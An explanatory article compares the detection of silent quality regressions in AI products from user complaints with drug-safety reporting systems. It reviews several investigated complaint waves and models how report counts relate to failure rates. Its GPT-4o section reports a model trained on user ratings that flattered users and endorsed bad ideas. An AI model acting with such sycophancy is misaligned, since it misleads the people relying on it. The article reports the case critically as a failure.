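# Detecting silent regressions in deployed AI models from user complaints

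## What a silent regression is, and how drug regulators use voluntary reports

A silent regression is a fall in the quality of a deployed AI product that its maker has not told users about, whether or not the maker knows of it. Users of chatbots and coding assistants often suspect one because the answers seem more careless than last month's, even though the name on the screen is the same. Drug regulators have worked on a similar problem since the 1960s. They use voluntary reports from patients and doctors to try to judge whether a medicine is doing harm that nobody noticed before it went on sale. How much their methods can help with AI complaints depends on what an AI product consists of and what its users report.

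### One name, many parts

The system that users call "the model" consists of separate parts, and its maker can change any of them without changing the product's name. Two engineering accounts of faults in Claude, a family of models from the US company Anthropic, give examples involving most of these parts. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025, and its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers March and April 2026.

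- Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and they hold what the model has learned. A maker can put a retrained set behind an old name.
- The serving stack is the hardware and software that run the weights and deliver the output. Claude runs on three kinds of chip, and in August 2025 a compiler fault on one of them sometimes removed the likeliest next word from consideration.
- Routing decides which server, or which of several models, answers a request. A routing error that same month sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for very long ones.
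- Default settings apply when the user chooses nothing. On March 4, 2026 Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort" in Claude Code, its programming assistant, from high to medium, so that the model thought for less time before answering.
- The system prompt is a standing set of instructions that the model receives along with the user's words. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line limiting the length of replies, and later found a 3% drop on one of its evaluations.
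- The harness is the program around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. A bug in Claude Code made it discard the model's earlier reasoning at every turn in some sessions, and Claude seemed forgetful.

None of the 2026 changes altered the model's weights or affected the API, the interface through which programmers call the model directly. Two people could therefore disagree about whether Opus 4.6 had become worse and both be right, if only one of them used it through the API.

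Regressions can also be silent to different degrees. Anthropic explained the lower effort setting in a dialog inside the product, so users had some notice, though many kept the new default and complained anyway. The memory bug was fully silent, since Anthropic did not know of it either. The length limit falls between the two, because Anthropic made the change on purpose but had seen no loss of quality in weeks of internal testing.

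### What users report

The complaint stream is the flow of user reports that a product works badly. Some users report privately to the maker, through a thumbs-down button or a command such as /bug or /feedback in Claude Code. Others post publicly on bug trackers, forums and social media. Private reports can help with diagnosis because they can let engineers read conversations that would otherwise be off limits. Anthropic restricts when its engineers may look at users' conversations, especially those that nobody has sent in as feedback. A post on X doesn't give engineers that access, though thousands of other users can read it.

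Most public complaints give a judgment with little supporting detail. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD who called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and described users who felt "gaslit" by the company's replies. Such complaints show that someone is dissatisfied and roughly when, but they usually lack the build number, settings, request and output, and almost never include an older answer to the same request for comparison. Those details matter because symptoms differed widely with the date and the features people used, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) recounts. Anthropic credited the discovery of the faults to users who sent feedback through the product or posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce.

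Makers can also communicate with users through a status page. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), for example, is an incident notice from September, after users had begun complaining in early August.

### Four explanations of a complaint wave

A complaint wave is a marked rise in the complaint stream, whatever its cause. It has four rival explanations.

The simplest explanation for complaints is real degradation, where some part of the product changed and made the output worse. Another is a rumour that the product has declined, which people repeat without good grounds. Some then begin to see faults in ordinary output because they expect them. Doctors call a bad experience caused or worsened by expectation a nocebo effect.

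User drift means that the product stayed the same while its users, their tasks, their setup or their expectations changed. For example, someone who started by asking for short scripts and now asks for whole applications will see more failures from the same model. Reporting contagion means that people complain because they have seen others complain. Their problems may be real, and may have existed for months before they reported them.

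These can all happen at once. Suppose a harness bug affects one user in fifty, a few of them post about it, and a newspaper picks up the story. Unaffected users then report old annoyances, and others read their next answer with suspicion. The product did get worse, but most of the complaints may come from users the bug never affected. Investigators therefore can't assume that a confirmed bug explains the whole wave of complaints, or rule out a real fault because a rumour is obviously spreading.

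### Why regulators collect voluntary reports

Before a drug goes on sale, its maker tests it in clinical trials that are too small to reveal rare harms and too short to reveal slow ones. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has about a one in four chance of including even one case. Once a million people have taken the drug, about a hundred will have suffered the side effect. A harm that takes two years to develop will not appear in a six-month trial of any size.

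Regulators therefore collect spontaneous reports, which are reports of suspected harm that people send voluntarily, outside any planned study. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still relies mainly on them to detect rare, serious harms. FDA's *The Public's Stake in Adverse Event Reporting* describes two cases. Reports of severe liver injury, many of them fatal, led to the withdrawal of the painkiller bromfenac in 1998, months after its approval. In 2000, the FDA received four reports of a serious bone-marrow condition within four months of approving the antibiotic linezolid, and the drug's label was then changed.

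Four reports can be enough to suspect a drug when the event is very uncommon, unexpected and soon after the first dose, because little else would explain it. A heart attack in an elderly patient is much weaker evidence, since heart attacks also happen without the drug. Most AI complaints are weak evidence for the same reason, because wrong answers and broken code occur every day in a product that is working normally. Anthropic found the early reports in both 2025 and 2026 hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

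### The life of one report

Suppose a woman taking afatinib, a lung-cancer drug, notices that her eyelashes are growing unusually long and tells her national regulator or the drug's manufacturer. The recipient first checks her report for the four elements that the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) requires: an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected product and an event. The guideline is the agency's edition of an international standard that the FDA has also adopted.

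"Identifiable" means only that a real person exists. An age group or a set of initials is enough for the patient, and the reporter may ask to remain anonymous. A social-media username alone is not enough, and a report that "twenty patients" had a problem does not count until someone obtains details of the individuals. Many public complaints about AI would fail this rule, which helps staff spot duplicates and ask follow-up questions.

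Staff then code the report. They keep the woman's own words and attach a standard term from MedDRA, a medical dictionary with five levels of terms, from very specific wording up to whole organ systems (*Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases*). Her phrase and a dermatologist's technical name for the same thing can then be counted together. They code drug names in a similar way. One report may name several drugs and several events, and reviewers consider each pairing. In *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026) had experts examine 215 US reports, which yielded 1,562 drug–event pairs. No common dictionary exists for placing AI complaints such as "lazy", "dumber" and "forgets everything" under agreed headings.

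The report then joins others in a database. In Europe this is EudraVigilance, which EMA runs. According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the database received 1.77 million reports on marketed medicines in 2025, covering about 1.1 million separate cases, and the agency checked more than 200,000 pairs of suspected duplicates. Software produces screening tables for each active substance every one, three or six months. Part of this screening is disproportionality analysis, which compares the share of one product's reports that concern a given problem with the same share for other products.

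Human reviewers then look for a signal, which is information suggesting a new or changed link between a product and a problem, strong enough to investigate but not proof. Under EU law, the possible causal link must be "of sufficient likelihood to justify verificatory action". EMA's glossary of drug-safety terms adds that a change in the frequency of a known reaction can count as a signal. This matters for AI because a silent regression is often an increase in familiar mistakes and rarely a new kind of failure.

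Few potential signals pass review. EMA examined 1,201 in 2025 and closed 894 (74%) as not valid. It kept 99 under observation, had 175 still open at the end of the year and passed 33 to its safety committee. National regulators sent the committee another 27. Of these 60 signals, the committee recommended new product information for 26, considered routine monitoring sufficient for 12 and referred one for a formal EU review; 21 remained undecided. Eyelash growth with afatinib was among the 26. A signal can rest on reports from many years, and 27% of EMA's potential signals came from scientific literature, so the figures don't mean that 1.77 million reports produced 26 useful results.

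In the United States, evaluating a signal may lead to a changed label, a programme to manage the risk, a withdrawal, further study or no action. The FDA publishes potential signals every quarter while it is still evaluating them. It warns in *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* that a drug's appearance on the list does not mean the drug caused the harm.

For over a decade the US database was called FAERS, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System, and most published research uses that name. On March 11, 2026, the FDA moved the data to AEMS, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. AEMS also replaces the separate systems for vaccines and animal drugs, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*. FAERS received more than two million reports in 2025, nearly three times its 2011 volume. The World Health Organization's global database,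 VigiBase, dates from 1968 and held over 40 million reports from more than 160 countries at the end of 2024, according to *VigiBase* (2026). EudraVigilance forwards reports to the WHO, so adding the databases' totals together would count some reports more than once.

### Matching drug terms to AI terms

Most of the vocabulary has a counterpart in AI products.

| Drug safety | AI product | Example |
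|---|---|---|
| Drug | Model, and the product around it | Opus 4.6 in Claude Code |
| Batch | Build: the harness version and the serving stack on that day | Claude Code v2.1.101 |
| Dose | Settings | Medium reasoning effort |
| Patient | User and task | A programmer resuming an old session |
| Other medicines taken | Other tools, and the user's own instructions | A plug-in |
| Adverse reaction | A fault that the output did not have before | Thai characters in an English answer |
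| Lack of effect | Output less useful than before | Code that needs more correction |

A silent regression most resembles a bad batch of a drug, where the name on the box is the same but the contents differ. However, the last row of the table complicates this comparison, because most complaints about AI allege lack of effect, and drug regulators give such reports lower priority. Under the international guideline, companies record these reports but submit them only where local rules require it, as those rules may for vaccines and contraceptives.

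A larger difficulty is that AI products change much faster than drugs. A drug's composition stays much the same for years while reports accumulate. Claude Code advanced fifteen version numbers in ten days, from v2.1.101 on April 10, 2026 to v2.1.116 on April 20, and changes to the serving stack may have no public version number. EudraVigilance's most frequent routine screening is monthly, and on that schedule a faulty build could be released and replaced before the first screening.

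A language model's output is also random. The model calculates probabilities for the next word and uses them to pick one at random, so the same request can succeed and then fail even when nothing has changed. One bad answer is therefore weak evidence of a regression. But a tester can send the same request a hundred times and count the failures, which a doctor can't do with a patient.

AI's clearest advantage over medicine is in the maker's records. The FDA cautions that its reports cannot be used to determine how often a harm occurs. That also requires a measure of exposure, which is the amount of use in which the problem could have arisen. An AI company's servers handle every request, so Anthropic could calculate that its 2025 routing error affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour. But a company cannot tell from such logs alone which answers were bad, and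 the logs belong to the company. Drug manufacturers must pass the reports they receive to regulators, and companies sent about 86% of the reports that reached EudraVigilance in 2025. An outside researcher studying an AI product normally has only the public complaints and no measure of exposure, which is a weaker position than a drug regulator's.

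## Complaint waves that were investigated, and what was found

Between April 2025 and September 2026, at least five large waves of complaints led an AI company to investigate and disclose some of what it found. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote detailed engineering accounts of three of them. OpenAI explained another, about GPT-4o, in two posts for a general audience. The only account of the most recent wave, about GPT-6 Astra, is a short list of faults that reached the press second-hand. Each time, the company found something wrong with its product, but the problem was seldom what users suspected and may explain only part of the complaints.

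### Claude, August to September 2025

Users began complaining in early August 2025 that Claude's answers had become worse, but the symptoms varied. Some users later found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer. Others got code with obvious syntax errors, and many noticed nothing wrong. Anthropic traced the problems to three separate bugs in its serving stack, which overlapped in late August.

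The routing error came first, on August 5, while Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change unintentionally sent many more short requests to those servers, and the share of affected requests peaked at 16% on August 31.

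Anthropic's routing is also "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tend to go to the server that answered the earlier one. Someone whose request went to the wrong server was therefore likely to get several poor answers in a row.

About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, although only 0.8% of requests did, because a programmer sends many requests. If each request carried an independent 0.8% risk, a user would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouting after about 44 requests. The real pattern was less even, because of the sticky routing and the peak at the end of August. The same bug can therefore look trivial or serious depending on whether exposure is measured by requests or by users.

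Exposure also varied by cloud platform. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. An outsider might have noticed the difference by sorting complaints by platform, though few people name their platform when they complain publicly.

The foreign characters came from a different bug. On August 25 Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear in that context. The corruption affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for eight. Anthropic didn't give the share of requests affected and said only that a small subset of users might have seen the corruption.

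The last bug, which was the hardest to find, affected how Claude picks its next token. Before choosing, the system keeps only the most probable tokens, typically those that together make up 99% or 99.9% of the probability. The model runs across many chips, and ranking the tokens exactly takes a lot of coordination between them, so Anthropic used a faster, approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens.

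In December 2024 its engineers noticed that the likeliest token sometimes went missing, and they added a workaround. They later attributed this to a mismatch between calculations at 16-bit and 32-bit precision. On August 26, 2025 they released a fix for the mismatch and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper compiler bug, which made the approximate method return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

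Whether this bug appeared depended on details that users couldn't see, such as which operations had run just before or whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A user who couldn't reproduce a bad answer might still have been right that something was broken.

Anthropic's normal checks missed all three bugs. The company runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try the model by hand, and releases changes to a small group first. The benchmarks did not pick up what users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Engineers also had no clear way to connect complaints to particular releases. Negative reports jumped on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change, but nobody immediately linked the two.

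That jump is the best evidence in this episode that complaints can closely track a real fault. Complaints had also been arriving in the earlier weeks, since about the time the routing error began, but they looked like the usual background complaints, and some of them probably were.

Anthropic opened its investigation in late August and corrected the routing logic on September 4, thirty days after the error began. The fix did not reach all of its own platforms until September 16. On September 2 the company rolled back the change that was corrupting output, and on September 4 it rolled back the change that caused the token-selection bug on Haiku 3.5. Engineers then noticed user complaints about Opus 3 that matched the same bug, and rolled back the change there on September 12. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too.

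Anthropic described two of the bugs on its status page on September 9 and published an account of all three on September 17. Both times, it denied that it lowers quality because of demand. Outsiders can't verify that denial, but deliberate rationing would not readily explain Thai characters in English answers.

### OpenAI's Codex, October 2025

Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, increased around September 15, 2025, when the company launched GPT-5-Codex, a new model for the agent. Users said Codex performed worse than before. Some reported that it took too long, switched languages mid-sentence, or deleted and recreated files. The Codex team saw no immediate sign of a decline in its own use of the product or in its main usage figures.

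In late October the team put some of its best engineers on the question full-time for a week. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported the results. (Tibo is Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex.) The summary was that the team had "not found a conclusive large issue" that would explain a steady decline. It had found a number of smaller ones:

- Some older hardware gave slightly worse results. The team tested each type of hardware separately and also looked at which technical conditions predicted that users would stop using Codex. Both methods pointed to the older machines, the second more weakly, and the team removed them.
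- Long sessions suffered from repeated summarising. When a conversation nearly fills the model's context window, Codex has the model write a summary, clears the conversation and carries on from the summary. Tests confirmed that performance fell with each additional summary in a session, and a growing share of sessions used the feature.
- A bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose led it into sequences unlike those it had learned from. This caused the switches of language. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.
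- When an edit to a file failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and wrote it again. That works unless something interrupts it halfway.

There was also some user drift, as users had connected more external tools to Codex over time. The team recommended simpler setups based on its tests.

The team also tested every version of the Codex command-line program from 0.40 onward, two months of prompt changes, and web search, and found that none of them had caused a regression. It then compared the exact tokens that reached the model over a period of months. The only difference was two extra newline characters around the description of the tools, which had no effect on performance. The complaints about slowness were partly wrong, since response times had improved overall, but in a few sessions the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits.

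Tibo gave no start date for the sampling bug or the trouble with older hardware, so there is no way to check whether either coincided with the rise in complaints. The team also did not estimate how much of the wave each finding explained. A bug in one session out of 400 could explain the complaints about language switching, but is unlikely to explain a general feeling that Codex had become worse. The summarising problem is a more likely explanation for that feeling because it affected people with long sessions, who were presumably among the heaviest users. But it involves both a weakness in the product and a change in how people used it, and the investigation did not separate the two.

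OpenAI announced the investigation nearly six weeks after launching GPT-5-Codex, but repairs were quick once it started. Within days, the team had improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact machine that produced the answer, and the team was soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. It also moved all of OpenAI's staff onto the setup that customers used.

### Claude Code, March to April 2026

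In March 2026, users began to say that Claude Code felt less intelligent. They later called it forgetful and repetitive, and some reached their usage limits sooner than expected. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Its executives then attributed the trouble to changes the company had listed in its public changelog. On April 23, Anthropic published a fuller explanation, citing the lower effort setting, the memory bug and the limit on the length of replies.

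Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium on March 4 because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed to freeze. In the company's own tests, medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, and it judged the trade-off worthwhile. It reversed the change on April 7, after customers said they would rather have the better answers by default.

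The memory bug, which lasted from March 26 to April 10, came from a change meant to save users money. Claude Code keeps a temporary copy of each conversation, called a cache, on Anthropic's servers so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every message. The cache expires after a long enough pause, which makes the next message expensive. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team said, in remarks reported by InfoQ, that someone returning to a conversation of 900,000 tokens could use up a significant part of their limit with a single message. Anthropic therefore decided to delete the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. The bug caused the deletion to repeat at every turn for the rest of the session.

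This made Claude lose track of why it had made earlier decisions. Each deletion also changed the stored conversation, so the cache no longer matched and the model had to reprocess more text. Anthropic believes this is why usage limits ran out faster. The complaints about forgetfulness and about usage limits therefore probably had the same cause, which anyone counting them separately would have missed.

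The length limit, in place from April 16 to April 20, was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task required more. Engineers found the 3% drop only during the investigation, when they removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests than they had before the release.

Anthropic did not report what share of sessions each of the three changes affected. The effort setting must have affected most users, because most kept the default. The memory bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. According to the company's dates, none of the changes was in effect between April 10 and April 16, at least for people running the latest version. Complaint counts for that week would help check whether the three changes explain the wave, but Anthropic's account does not include any.

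Estimates of how much quality fell also differ widely. According to Nolan, Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, told Forbes that his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of its test tasks, almost the same as the 51% for the older Opus 4.1. These figures and Anthropic's 3% measure different things. Kennedy's is the closest to what a working programmer would notice, but Nolan's article doesn't give the dates or method of the measurement.

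Several coincidences made the memory bug harder for Anthropic to find. Many employees used internal builds that differed from the public one, and an internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce. An unrelated change in how the program displayed the model's thinking suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tried the public version. The faulty code had also passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated tests. Anthropic later had two of its models review the same code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

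Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March and published a full explanation about seven weeks later. Finding and confirming the cause of the memory bug took more than a week of that time. Anthropic could immediately tell that the API was unaffected, so the fault had to be in Claude Code or the products built on the same software.

InfoQ reported that one user disputed the result. The user still found the length instructions in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them, and got better output by counteracting them. This is one person's experience without a controlled comparison. However, the symptoms described in Stella Laurenzo's analysis of 6,852 session files fit Anthropic's three causes well.

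The motive is harder to settle. Many users believed that Anthropic was short of computing power and was rationing it. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but maintained that the faults had specific technical causes and that it never degrades its models on purpose. But it deliberately made Claude Code think less by default, partly to make users' limits last longer. Users who suspected a cut in the computation spent on each answer were right about that change, whatever the motive.

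### GPT-4o, April 2025

The faults in Claude and Codex were mostly in the software and hardware around the model. GPT-4o is the only one of the five cases in which the maker traced the complaints to new training of the model itself. In late April 2025, when GPT-4o powered ChatGPT for most users, people began posting conversations in which ChatGPT flattered them and approved of plainly bad ideas, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI published its account in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on April 29 and in a longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2.

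OpenAI released the update to all GPT-4o users in ChatGPT over April 24 and 25. It told users about the update but later admitted that its release notes contained too little detail about what had changed. During training, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, and OpenAI concluded that this reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

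Before the release, some expert testers warned OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had no data to support the testers' impression. It relied on the favourable results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

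The company took about two days to recognize that something was wrong, and by April 27 it had changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. It began restoring the previous version on April 28, and the rollback took about another day. The fault was much easier to notice than the early routing error in Claude because it reached every user of the model at once and a single screenshot could show it.

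The ratings were misleading, which is awkward for anyone who wants to use complaints as evidence. People liked individual answers from a model that the public then found objectionable. A company that watched only its feedback buttons could have mistaken this regression for an improvement.

### GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra drew praise at its launch and complaints within about a week. *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), a self-published article on the Chinese site Phoenix (凤凰网), collected some of the complaints on September 15. Forum users said the model had become much worse, especially for people writing in Chinese, and that OpenAI was sending many of them to weaker models without telling them. Users elsewhere complained more about failed connections. The article attributed the problems to a shortage of computing power but offered no evidence.

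The article also recommended a web page that was supposed to identify which model had really answered. Users gave the model three challenges and pasted the results into the page. The method relies on language models being bad at generating random numbers, with each model tending to produce different ones. This could in principle test the claim about rerouting, but a different system prompt or setting might also change which numbers a model produces. A mismatch would therefore be weak evidence of rerouting without an error rate for the test, which the article didn't give.

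By then OpenAI had acknowledged some faults. On September 12, *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026), from the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网), reported a statement in which Tibo listed three problems that his team had found with users' help and had now dealt with.

One complaint wave concerned "skills", sets of instructions that a coding agent loads when a task seems to call for them. Some skills written for earlier models were activating too often with Astra or preventing it from checking its own work. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* gives developers related advice, recommending that they revise old instructions to avoid overloading the model's context. The problem was nearly the reverse of user drift, since the users' files had stayed the same while the model changed.

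An optional experiment in how Codex managed its context could also make the model stop too early or answer an old message instead of the latest one. Tibo estimated that this had affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users, and the team switched the experiment off. The team also removed some misconfigured "engines", apparently part of the serving stack, which had measurably lowered quality for a small part of the traffic.

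Sina's report does not give start dates for these faults, the size of the drop, or the reason testing before the launch missed them. OpenAI released a new version of the ChatGPT and Codex software on September 15. Some users said it helped, but complaints continued.

The allegation of rerouting remains unresolved. It is absent from Tibo's list as Sina reported it, which neither confirms nor denies it. A badly configured server and a weaker model might look much the same to users, so the faulty engines could explain some of the suspicion. Nobody has published evidence that would settle whether rerouting occurred, such as routing records for the users who complained.

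### What users got right and wrong

| Episode | Right | Wrong or unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2025 | Some answers had become worse, and the problem grew at the end of August | Anthropic found bugs and denied lowering quality to cope with demand |
| Codex, 2025 | Long sessions went badly, and the model sometimes switched language | The team found no single large decline |
| Claude Code, 2026 | The product thought less and forgot more | The model's weights had not changed; the motive for the lower effort setting is still in dispute |
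| GPT-4o, 2025 | The update had made the model sycophantic | Very little |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Several faults had lowered quality for some users | Rerouting to weaker models is unproven |

Users were better at noticing problems than at explaining them, because they see only the output, and a routing error, a compiler bug and deliberate rationing can all produce the same careless answer. The GPT-4o problem was easier to explain because the change was obvious and came right after an update that people knew about. In the other cases, the most useful complaints described a specific symptom that engineers could look for, such as a switch into Korean halfway through a reply.

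### Why these cases give no rate of true alarms

The makers found faults in all five cases, but this doesn't establish that complaint waves are nearly always justified, because the makers investigated themselves using records that nobody else can see. Their admissions are fairly credible, since a company gains little by inventing an embarrassing bug, but their denials deserve less weight. Outsiders mostly have to take Anthropic's or OpenAI's word that it found no large decline or never reduces quality on purpose.

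A thorough search of a complicated system will usually find something wrong. The Codex team spent a week testing hypotheses and found several small faults, but it might have found as many when nobody was complaining. Neither company has reported an equally intensive search during a quiet period, so finding a bug during a wave of complaints does not show that the bug caused the complaints.

Many complaint waves never lead to a detailed public account. In May 2026, for example, users complained about GPT-5.5 in Codex. According to aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, Sottiaux acknowledged the reports on May 15 and announced the next morning that his team had fixed two issues that "could explain" about 48 hours of degradation. Outsiders can't tell from such short posts how many people were affected or whether the fixes accounted for the complaints.

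Another wave reached the Chinese press in November 2026. 新浪网's *Claude、GPT 集体降智？* (2026) described complaints about Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol while outside test scores had hardly fallen. This may have been a false alarm, or the tests may have missed a fault that reached only some users, as Anthropic's did in 2025. If the companies find nothing, they have little reason to publish a long report saying so, and the wave will be missing from the record.

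Selective publication could distort the apparent share of complaint waves that have a real fault behind them. Suppose 100 waves occur, 20 of them with a real fault, and companies publish inquiries into half of the real ones and one in twenty of the false alarms. The public then sees 14 inquiries, 10 of which confirm a fault, so 71% of waves appear justified when the true figure is 20%. The published rate could also be too low if companies kept quiet about their worst faults. Estimating the real rate would require listing waves before anyone knew the outcome and investigating each one.

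## Why the number of complaints is not the number of failures

The number of complaints about an AI product depends on how often it fails, but also on how much people use it and how readily they report a failure. Some people also complain when nothing was wrong. A simple formula combines these:

R = (E × f × p) + B

R is the expected number of reports in a period, such as a week. E is exposure, for example the number of sessions. f is the failure rate, the chance that a session gives a bad result. p is the chance that the user reports a bad result. B is the number of reports about sessions in which nothing was wrong.

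A silent regression raises f, but user drift can raise it too. Counting complaints gives only R, and many combinations of the other four numbers give the same R.

Suppose a chatbot normally handles a million sessions a week, and 5% of them go badly. Users report 1% of the bad sessions and send another 100 reports that are not caused by a fault, so the maker can expect 600 reports. The table compares that week with four others.

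| Week | Sessions (E) | Failure rate (f) | Chance of a report (p) | Reports without a fault (B) | Expected reports (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000,000 | 5% | 1% | 100 | 600 |
| Twice as much use | 2,000,000 | 5% | 1% | 200 | 1,200 |
| Users readier to report | 1,000,000 | 5% | 2.2% | 100 | 1,200 |
| A false rumour | 1,000,000 | 5% | 1% | 700 | 1,200 |
| A hidden regression | 1,000,000 | 10% | 0.5% | 100 | 600 |

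Heavier use, a greater readiness to report and a false rumour each double the complaints while the failure rate stays at 5%. In the week of the hidden regression, the failure rate doubles but the number of complaints stays the same, because users have become half as likely to report a bad result. They might report less if the maker moved the feedback button into a menu, or if they decided that nobody read their reports. A fall in use would hide the regression almost as well. If there were half as many sessions, 10% of them failed and users reported the usual 1% of failures, the maker would receive 550 reports, including 50 where nothing had failed.

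Between 2017 and 2018, reports of adverse drug reactions in Germany rose from 5.6 to 12.3 per 10,000 patients with at least one outpatient prescription (Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues, 2026, *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*). Nearly all the growth came from consumers reporting non-serious reactions. Reports of serious reactions stayed between 2.9 and 3.4 per 10,000 from 2012 to 2020.

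The most likely cause is an EU rule that took full effect in November 2017 and required drug companies to send non-serious reports to EudraVigilance. Patients may have been telling companies about the same headaches for years. The rule raised the formula's p, the chance that a bad experience ended up in the database. Separating serious from non-serious reports revealed this change, which correcting for exposure could not do.

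A new feedback button could have the same effect on an AI product. The Codex team improved its feedback command in October 2025 while it was also repairing faults. The improved command may have raised p, so report counts from those weeks would be hard to interpret.

### Under-reporting

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), the source of the usual estimate of p for drugs, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers searched intensively for side effects in hospitals or general practice, so their findings could be compared with the reports regulators had received. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported, so p was about 6%.

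In the middle half of the studies, 82% to 98% of cases went unreported, so p, the share of cases reported, ranged from 2% to 18%. If a regulator has 60 reports, the number of cases could therefore be anywhere from about 330 to 3,000, so no single multiplier will convert reports into cases.

*Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (2017) found an even wider range in the US database. It compared the number of reports of known side effects with the number expected from drug labels, reference works and published papers. For statins, reports covered between 0.01% and 44% of the expected cases, depending on the side effect. For some other drugs the figure was over 100%. Since p can't exceed 100%, either the expected number was too low or some reports described events that the drug had not caused. Dubrall and colleagues think most older estimates are out of date because reporting rules have changed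 and the number of reports has grown.

Under-reporting distorts totals more than trends. If p stays at 1% in the chatbot example and the failure rate doubles, reports rise from 600 to 1,100, which is easy to notice even though 99% of bad sessions remain unreported. Trends become misleading when p changes.

Measuring p requires a second, more thorough count. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compares voluntary reports of side effects from two kinds of eye drops, per 10,000 daily doses sold, with the side effects per 10,000 daily doses in a study that actively looked for them. An AI company could examine a random sample of sessions, identify the bad ones and check how many of the affected users had sent a report.

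*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant called Cider Chat for nine weeks. The assistant gave about 36,000 answers, and users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of them, or 0.6%. The researchers also used software to judge users' satisfaction from what they typed next, which worked for about 67% of conversations. The rest consisted of a single message, so there was no reaction to judge.

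The 0.6% figure counts praise as well as complaints, and its denominator includes good answers, so it doesn't measure p, the share of bad answers that users report. But it limits how high p could be. If one answer in ten was bad and every click was a thumbs-down on a bad answer, users would still have reported only about 6% of the bad answers. No AI company appears to have published an estimate of p. For public posts, p is probably even lower, because writing a post takes more effort than clicking a button.

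### Which failures people report

Doctors are more likely to report side effects that are serious, unexpected or linked to a new drug, according to earlier research that Dubrall and colleagues cite. But many serious side effects still go unreported. In the general-practice studies in Hazell and Shakir's review that made the comparison, a median of 95% of all side effects and 80% of the more serious ones went unreported. In hospitals, even among the serious ones, 95% went unreported.

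Reporting can also vary between places. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which large areas of skin peel off. Only 4% of 674 episodes over six years reached the national reporting programme. At one Australian centre, staff had reported the cases of 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

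Whether users of an AI product report a fault probably depends more on how strange it looks than on how severe it is. Thai characters in an English answer are obvious and easy to photograph, while a subtle mistake in working code may go unnoticed for weeks. Suppose a character bug affects one session in 1,000 and users report 10% of cases, while a reasoning fault affects one in 100 and users report 0.2%. A million sessions will then produce 100 reports of strange characters and 20 of bad reasoning, although the reasoning fault is ten times as common.

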